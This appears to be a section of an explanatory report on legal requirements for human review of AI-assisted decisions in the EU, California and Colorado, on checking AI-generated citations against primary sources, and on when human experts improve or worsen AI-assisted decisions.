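In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a credit score falls outside Article 22 if a person later makes the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers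 made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. If the score had counted as mere preparation, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the bank's decision and the bank generally could not explain how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

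So a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusals. But the judgment does not specify how often staff must depart from a score before their reliance on it no longer counts as strong. Careful officers using an accurate score would also refuse most people who score badly, so a high refusal rate among them does not prove that nobody checked. To show that its officers make the decisions, a lender should record which low-scoring applicants they accepted and why.

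According to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human reviewer's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Article 22 may change. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on a wider set of data protection changes. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a common text that changes it.

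### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's human-oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces in full. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It includes software that filters job applications, marks students' work, decides who qualifies for public benefits, prices life or health insurance, or ranks emergency calls. It also includes credit scoring, but not the detection of financial fraud.

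Many uses of an AI adviser are not on the list. The justice entry covers systems that help courts and similar bodies interpret the law, so it does not cover a chatbot that answers a shop owner's question about her rental contract or accounting software that tells a bakery owner how to deduct a car.

A developer may conclude that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, but it must document its reasons and register. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, which are always high-risk under the provision, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Credit scoring is profiling, so a developer of scoring software cannot use this exception.

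The duties fall on two parties. Article 14 applies to the developer, which the Act calls the provider. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
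- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

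For most systems, neither article requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, so an employer might supervise a tool that ranks applicants by checking samples and watching its error rate. Even if that satisfies the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR could still prevent the employer from rejecting applicants automatically.

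The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4% of false matches. In practice the share would be higher, because both checkers look at the same two faces and are likely to find the same pairs confusing.

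EU or national lawmakers can waive the second checker for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to someone losing their liberty. Even with a waiver, when police use such a system to search for a suspect after the event, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on its output.

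None of these duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. For AI systems covered through product safety laws, such as those in many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

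According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the duties begin will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs scoring software in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. The lender would also have a reason to put off major improvements, since a significant design change would bring the software under the Act.

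Two related provisions have earlier dates. Deployers already have to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems, though the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of a right to an explanation. For most Annex III systems, people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on the system can ask the deployer what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the provisions that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

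### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Critics of Article 14 object that it treats automation bias as something reviewers should keep in mind, when much of the bias comes from how the software and the job are designed. Suppose a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation before the file, has forty seconds per case and must fill in a form each time she disagrees. She will probably follow the recommendation even if she knows about automation bias.

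The trial in Pakistan gives this objection some support, since wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had taken a course on AI. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

Defenders of the Act can reply that awareness is only one of Article 14's requirements. Developers must also provide suitable interfaces, and build safeguards into the system or specify ones for the deployer to add. Overall, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a reviewer with forty seconds per case cannot do. Deployers must give overseers the necessary support, which a regulator could interpret as including time. The Omnibus also keeps the European Commission's duty to publish guidelines on applying both articles.

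This reply is convincing about what the Act lets a regulator demand, but less convincing about what organisations will do. Neither article sets a maximum workload, a minimum catch rate or a rule about when the reviewer sees the AI's answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement such as effective oversight. It notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

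An inspector can easily confirm that reviewers attended a course on automation bias, but finding out whether they catch errors requires a test with known errors. Unless the guidelines call for such test results, many deployers will probably submit only the attendance list.

### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency issued regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They cover significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. Sourcepoint, a privacy software company, reports that businesses do not have to comply with the duties specific to automated decisions until 1 January 2027.

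The rules apply only if technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must meet three conditions:

1. They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
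3. They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the system. If not, the business must tell people about the system and generally let them opt out. Lowenstein Sandler (2025), another law firm, describes an exception to the opt-out for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Those businesses must still tell people about the system.

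### Colorado's review after a refusal

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 applies whenever an automated output is more than a minor factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, even if a person took part in the decision. The law would usually cover a ranking that a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview.

Under Colorado's law, consequential decisions are those about education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. The General Assembly made large exceptions. Insurers already subject to the state's rules on predictive models count as compliant in their insurance business. Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except in decisions about employment. The law also does not cover fraud prevention.

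For decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. The person can then ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data and to provide "meaningful human review". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can have a wrong income figure corrected but has no right under the law to have the resulting score changed.

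The deployer must choose a reviewer who is trained for the task and has authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the system's purpose and main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output.

This is the most demanding of the definitions discussed here. A reviewer who only rereads the AI's summary has not considered primary evidence, and one who upholds every refusal will struggle to prove that they do not default to the system. But the deployer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. A company might argue that ten minutes of staff time is too much for a small loan. The legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, omits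 this limit from its sentence on the right to review, so a person who relied on that sentence would expect more than the law requires.

### One refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2028 a woman asks her bank for a loan to repair her roof. The bank's own AI system, in service since January 2028, gives her a score below the bank's cut-off. The score is wrong because the system missed two years of on-time payments. A loan officer looks at the score for five seconds and refuses the loan.

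| | European Union | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the refusal covered? | Yes. The AI Act lists credit scoring, and the officer's glance probably does not take the refusal outside GDPR Article 22 | Lending is covered and the officer failed the second condition, but a federal privacy exemption may remove her data from the rules | Yes, because the score affected the outcome |
| Who must review, and when? | Trained overseers supervise the system. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can also ask for human intervention in her case | Nobody before the refusal. The bank must offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn it | A trained person chosen by the bank, if she asks after the refusal and review is commercially reasonable |
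| What is a real review? | One by a person with authority to change the result, who considers all relevant data | One by a person who understands the score, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | One by a person with authority who considers available primary evidence and does not default to the score |
| Since when? | GDPR: May 2018. AI Act: 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

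California's rules protect loan applicants less than the California column suggests. The state's privacy act does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, which covers most of what a person tells a bank when applying for a household loan. The bank could therefore owe the applicant nothing under the California rules, even though they list lending.

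In Colorado, the woman's request should lead to the right result if the reviewer does the job properly. Her payment record is primary evidence, and a reviewer who opened it would find the missing payments. If the bank refused to review the case, she could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the new law.

Suppose instead that the officer had spent ten minutes on the application, read the payment record, noticed the missing payments and still refused the loan because the woman's income was too low. California's rules would no longer apply, because the officer would have met all three conditions. In the EU, the refusal would probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act's duties would still apply. In Colorado, the woman could still ask for a review if the score had affected the refusal.

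A European applicant could rely only on the GDPR if the bank had refused her in March 2027, or if it had put the system into service before December 2027 and not changed it significantly.

### Does California reward a nominal reviewer?

In California, a business that names a human reviewer can avoid telling people about the system and letting them opt out. Critics can say that this rewards companies for putting a name on a form. The California Chamber of Commerce asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement in its comments on the draft (CalChamber, 2025). The agency narrowed its definition in May 2025, after broad criticism of the earlier draft.

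Under the rules as written, though, a nominal reviewer does not qualify. Someone who signs refusals without opening the files fails the second condition, and the business must then meet all the requirements it tried to avoid. Manatt, a law firm, likewise describes a reviewer who weighs the output against other information. According to the National Law Review, the exemption is likely to be expensive to use because the people with authority to change decisions tend to be fairly senior.

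It is hard to verify that the review is real. A training certificate and a job description can prove the first and third conditions, but the second depends on what the reviewer does with each case, which outsiders cannot see. People who receive no notice that a system scored them are unlikely to complain about how someone reviewed the score, so a business could wrongly claim the exemption for a long time.

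A lender that handles 10,000 applications a month needs about 833 hours of reviewers' time if each review takes five minutes, but only about 56 if each takes twenty seconds. If nobody investigates, it gets the same exemption either way. A regulator can make a simple first check by dividing the hours reviewers worked by the number of cases. A lender whose reviewers average twenty seconds per case would struggle to show that they analysed anything besides the score.

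The exemption also encourages some businesses to review cases properly instead of letting software refuse people, because a proper review may cost less than notices, opt-outs and appeals. Colorado's approach offers no such incentive to review cases beforehand, and it helps only people who ask. A person who assumes that the computer was right, or who needs the flat or the job this week, may never ask. California's three conditions would exclude nominal reviewers if someone checked, so the objection to its rule is mainly an argument for inspections.

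### Medical decisions reserved for clinicians

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on whether the treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may decide that. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

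This law specifies the reviewer's profession as well as their authority. A senior claims manager might meet the three conditions in the privacy regulations, but could not lawfully refuse a back operation as unnecessary. A dermatologist might not qualify either if the case involved spinal surgery. The insurer may still use AI to gather records or suggest an answer, so the clinician who decides can be as prone to automation bias as any other reviewer.

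A 2016 US federal statute exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them. These conditions apply to the software and do not require anyone to review a decision.

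A program that recommends an antibiotic could qualify if it shows the patient's test results, the guideline it applied and the reasoning that connects them. The mammography software in the earlier experiments could not qualify, because it analyses images, and neither does software that advises patients directly.

The FDA revised its guidance on the test in January 2026. In the 2022 version, the agency expected exempt software to offer a choice of recommendations. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares clinicians from reading pointless alternatives, but they may see one confident answer and have no others to compare it with.

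The test for exemption is whether a clinician can check the software's advice, but clinicians who can check it might not do so. A hospital that buys exempt software still has to give its doctors time to read the basis for a recommendation, and should find out whether they read it.

### What AI companies' terms require

AI companies' contracts also require human review for some uses of their models. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 15 September 2025 sets extra conditions for what it calls high-risk uses. These include legal, medical, insurance and financial advice, and decisions about employment, housing and admission to education. A qualified professional in the field must review the advice or decision before it becomes final or reaches the person concerned. The organisation must also disclose that it uses AI.

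These conditions apply when a consumer receives the output, not when one business serves another. A bank that used Anthropic's model to assess the roof loan would need a qualified person to review the refusal. The bakery owner from the earlier example might not have this protection when she uses her accounting software, because she is a business customer.

OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as credit, employment, housing, insurance and education.

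The second rule does not specify a licensed reviewer, so a trained loan officer could review a refusal. The policy also does not define "appropriate involvement". A law firm that has a solicitor read every letter before it goes out would meet the requirement however the term is read. It is less clear whether a website would meet it by having a solicitor approve a template once and then sending thousands of individual letters. It is safer to have a solicitor check each letter whose advice depends on the client's own facts.

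Both companies' rules apply mainly to people and organisations that advise others or make decisions for them. The shop owner who asks a chatbot about her own contract does not have to hire a solicitor before she acts on the reply, though she may still need one for the reasons explained in the threshold calculation.

An AI company's usage policy gives little protection to the person affected by a decision. The company can suspend a customer that breaks the policy, but it rarely sees how the customer reviews decisions, and a borrower whom a bank refuses is not a party to the contract. In a lawsuit, the borrower could still cite the breach as evidence that the bank was careless. AI companies can change their policies at short notice, so a deployer should keep a dated copy of the version in force when it made each decision.

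## Checking AI claims against primary sources

Under Colorado's law, reviewers must consider the available primary evidence, but they have to work out for themselves how to test an AI adviser's claim against it. When the claim cites a source, they can ask four questions in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain the words or figure that the AI adviser attributes to it?
3. Does it support the claim?
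4. Is it current, and does it apply to this case?

Checking in this order saves time because the quickest checks come first. Looking up a court case takes seconds, finding a passage in it takes minutes, and understanding the passage may take an hour. If the source doesn't exist, the arbiter can skip the later checks. A claim that fails a check may still be true, so the arbiter can look for a better source before dropping it.

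### One citation, four questions

In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery that they had revised with generative AI, without verifying the citations. Lori Will (2026), the judge who dealt with the errors, used one citation as an example in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision of the same court, for the principle that people who owe duties to a company nearly always have financial interests aligned with it.

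*Perconti* exists, which settles the first question. Anyone can check whether a case exists with a free tool such as Citation Lookup, described in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in a public database. It would flag an invented case but not *Perconti*.

For the second question, the lawyer searches the decision for the words quoted in the brief. If someone has turned the quotation into a paraphrase, there are no exact words to find, and the lawyer has to go straight to checking whether the decision supports the brief's claim.

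Will found that the idea does not appear in the cited decision, *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. A lawyer who read the decision would have noticed that the idea was missing.

Will therefore did not need to ask whether *Perconti* was still good law. If it had supported the brief, the lawyer would have had to check whether a higher court had overturned it and whether its facts were similar enough to those of the new dispute. To find out whether a decision has been overturned, lawyers use a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated it.

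| Question | How to answer it | Errors it catches | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in an official or independent database | Invented cases, studies and statutes | False content attributed to a real source |
| Does it contain the words or figure? | Search the original and read the surrounding text | Invented quotations and altered numbers | A real quotation that means something else in context |
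| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage with its conditions and exceptions | Misstated rulings and missed conditions | A rule that has since changed |
| Is it current and applicable? | Check the date, later changes, and the places and people it covers | Overturned rulings, old deadlines and another state's rules | Anything the AI adviser left out |

The same questions apply to the shop owner's rental contract. Clause 9 passes the first two but fails the third because of the minimum term. She should also check that she has the signed version and that no later amendment replaced the clause.

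None of the four questions would reveal an omission, such as a renewal date that the chatbot left out. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these mistakes could still have correct citations throughout. Hicks recommends relying on a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch this kind of mistake.

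### What happens when lawyers skip the check

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A smaller British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

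Charlotin's total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. The total also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained unnoticed mistakes.

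Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes mainly to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But the kind of error may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. An opponent can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read a real case to find that a brief misstates it. Some of the decline could therefore be because errors have become harder to notice.

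The Delaware dispute shows that a lawyer can correct a quotation and still leave a false claim in place. On 27 January, the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. When the defendants objected, he wrote that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

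Will rejected that complaint in her order of 1 July, because the parties had nothing to negotiate about false citations. She ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and to say whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. In November she fined him $2,500, which he had to pay himself, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

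An Oregon federal court dealt with a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in December 2025. Lawyers had deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up, and that the case led to a sum of about $110,000, the largest in the database for a US case involving a lawyer.

In July 2026, another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, sanctioned a lawyer who had represented a dismissed prison employee. The employer's lawyers had complained that his brief cited two opinions and at least five quotations that did not exist. When asked where they came from, he said only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions". The judges suspected AI but did not need to prove it, because they expected accurate work either way. According to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's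 fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), they criticised his lack of candour, ordered him to pay the employer's legal fees for the sanctions request and referred him to the court's disciplinary committee.

Judges have been more lenient with lawyers who admit the mistake. In August, a federal judge sitting in Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, partly because the lawyer understood how serious the error was (Choe-Groves, 2026). She warned that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

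### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Delaware court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law." An invented case is not existing law. The federal Rule 11 is similar, and the appeals court that covers Delaware and Pennsylvania has held that a lawyer can violate it through negligence, without meaning to deceive anyone.

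The signer may ask someone else to help with the check but remains responsible for it. In the Delaware case, a junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations, and the signing lawyer at first blamed the paralegal's review. Will wrote that the duty is "nondelegable", so the lawyer could not fulfill it by relying on a paralegal, let alone on an AI program.

In a Kansas patent case, the judge applied this duty to a whole team. She fined one lawyer $5,000 for using ChatGPT without verifying the results. She also fined two lawyers at another firm $3,000 each and the local lawyer $1,000, as ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* reports. The local lawyer had signed documents without checking their citations. The most junior lawyer received only a reprimand because his supervisors had neither told nor expected him to check the substance, according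 to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly.

Courts do not always treat local lawyers this way. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The short deadline did not excuse him from the duty, though it may have reduced his penalty.

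Under the Delaware rule, a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Brinsa reports that Will made an exception for this firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. A policy and training records can therefore protect an organisation from a penalty even when they fail to prevent the error.

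Florida now has a more specific rule. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), filings must include a verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". The rule clearly covers existence and wording, but a lawyer might argue that an accurate quotation from an overturned decision satisfies it. Even then, the general duty to rely on existing law would still apply.

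Other organisations can give their own signatures a similar meaning. A finance manager who signs an AI-assisted report could certify that she opened the ledger for every figure that a decision depends on.

### How often AI answers misuse their sources

Some of the best evidence on whether cited sources support AI claims comes from medicine. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to several AI models. They split the answers into statements, paired each statement with its cited source, and used another AI model to compare the roughly 58,000 pairs. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support in the source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These percentages are approximate because the model making the comparisons agreed with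 the consensus of doctors 88% of the time.

Products built for lawyers have the same weakness, even though they search legal databases before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading research tools on more than 200 legal questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. According to UNC Law Library, the tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%. A law firm that bans general chatbots but trusts a specialist product would miss these errors.

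In early 2026, *The New York Times* commissioned a test of the AI summaries above Google's search results, using questions on general topics. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that between 37% and 56% of the summaries, depending on the model, cited sources that did not support their claims. An unsupported answer can still be true, so these figures overstate how often the summaries misled anyone. But they show that a link beside a sentence is weak evidence that the linked page supports it.

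AI tools can also have trouble identifying a source. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave eight AI search products material from 200 news articles and asked them to name each article and its publisher. The products answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*.

Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced. An organisation can repeat the medical researchers' method on its current system. It would take fifty answers from its own work, open every cited source and count the statements that their cited sources don't support.

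Few people open the sources. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) reports that they clicked a link inside the AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and the figure does not cover people at work who were checking something important. But developers cannot assume that readers will catch unsupported claims just because the links are there.

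Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. A manager who checked a few reports against their sources each month would change that.

False references have also entered the documents that people use for checking. In an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, researchers found that the rate of made-up references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. These references often appeared in review articles that shape clinical guidelines. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that the researchers think language models are the likely cause. A citation in another paper is therefore no longer sufficient evidence that a study exists, and anyone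 who wants to confirm it should find the study itself.

### Voting information

Questions about how to vote are among the easiest to settle from a primary source, but chatbots still get many of them wrong. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, NPR, 2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

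Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

If the error rate is 14% and errors are independent, a voter who asks five questions has about a 53% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. She could avoid that risk by spending a minute on her state's official election website. States United explains that this site is the right source because the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first.

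For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran an earlier test in June. They asked six models the same kinds of question about ten states and compared the 900 answers in English with ones they had compiled from official sources. About 12% were outdated or inaccurate, including two that gave the wrong date for Election Day. Another 16% were essentially correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity.

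The researchers chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, so the rates may be lower elsewhere. They also asked each question only once. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The choice of sources had no clear connection with accuracy, so a voter could not have judged an answer by its list of links.

States United found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google about three states in January and February. But ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses. The share was 88.2% when people asked for their nearest polling place, probably because ChatGPT could not know the voter's address. A developer could make the same referral standard for every question about deadlines and eligibility.

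An official page settles a date or an address, but may not settle whether a particular person can vote. Someone with a criminal conviction, or with homes in two states, may read the eligibility rules and still not know how they apply, and should then ask the election office.

### Mathematical proofs

Checking sources can miss errors in mathematical reasoning. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (such as a minus where there should be a plus), as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A reader who checked every citation in those three papers could have confirmed that each cited theorem existed, was stated correctly and applied to the problem, and still missed the mistake, because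 it was in the reasoning.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). To use Lean, a proof checker, the author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program then applies fixed rules to confirm that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, rather than estimating whether it looks plausible. Lean would reject a formal proof containing a step with the wrong sign.

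Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, nobody needs to go through the steps again. An expert still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove. For example, suppose a warehouse manager wants proof that a new ordering system will never let the warehouse promise more goods than it has in stock. A programmer writes the stock as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and proves that it never falls below zero. But Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so the proof is correct even if the warehouse promises five boxes when it has three.

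The expert should also look for added assumptions, since an author can declare an unproved statement to be an axiom. Then the expert compares the formal theorem with the manuscript, because readers will rely on the English version. Lean cannot determine whether the result is new or important, which takes further judgement. A mathematician also has to check the reasoning in the roughly 400 manuscripts (55%) that have no proof code.

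### When reading the source is enough

Reading the source is often the easiest check, as with the publisher's licence, and sometimes it is the only one needed. It is enough when the document has authority over the matter, its wording is plain, and applying it doesn't depend on anything outside it. For example, a passenger can read an airline's policy to see whether it allows refunds after travel. But an expert should read the source when its meaning depends on other rules or specialist methods.

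| Claim | Primary source | Who should read it |
|---|---|---|
| The registration deadline is 5 October | The state's election website | The voter |
| A customer has paid an invoice | The bank record | Anyone with access to the account |
| A tenant may leave after twelve months | The signed lease | The tenant, then a solicitor if the law might override the lease |
| A drug suits a particular patient | The trial report and the patient's records | A doctor who can judge whether the trial's patients were similar |
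| A court ruling supports an argument | The ruling and its later history | A lawyer |
| An AI system has proved a theorem | The formal statement and proof | A proof checker for the steps, and a mathematician for the statement |

People without training can still do part of the work in the lower rows. The patient's daughter can confirm that the trial exists and reported the figure in the AI's answer. If the trial included only adults under 65 and her father is 80, she has good reason to ask his doctor whether the result applies to him, even though she cannot judge that herself.

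A second AI system's confirmation does not count as a source check if that system never opened the source. It may have learned the same mistake from similar training data or accepted the premise of the question. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 case, lawyers cited fake cases that ChatGPT had generated. When those cases were questioned, the lawyers gave the court copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more false citations.

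Even a system that has opened the source can misread it, as the legal research tools did. The arbiter can use a second system to find the relevant passage and then read that passage in the original. De la Fuente and colleagues similarly had an AI model compare the chatbots' answers with the official information and flag possible errors, and seven analysts then made the final assessments using the official material. A flag from the second system gives the arbiter a reason to read more closely, but the arbiter has to open the source before recording any claim as checked, even if the second system's output supports it.

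## What domain experts add and when they make decisions worse

When reading the source is not enough, people usually ask a domain expert to review the AI adviser's answer. This helps only if the expert can tell right answers from wrong ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

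The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, gave 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g (the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of results). On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone, by a medium to large margin (g = 0.64). AI advice therefore made people better at these tasks, but an organisation would often have done better still by using the AI's answers unchanged.

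### Who is better at the task

People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people sorted bird photographs and looked for fake hotel reviews, with the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
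|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

AI advice removed nearly half of the mistakes people made alone when classifying birds. It also greatly improved their judgments of reviews, but they would have done better still by copying the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling an AI that can.

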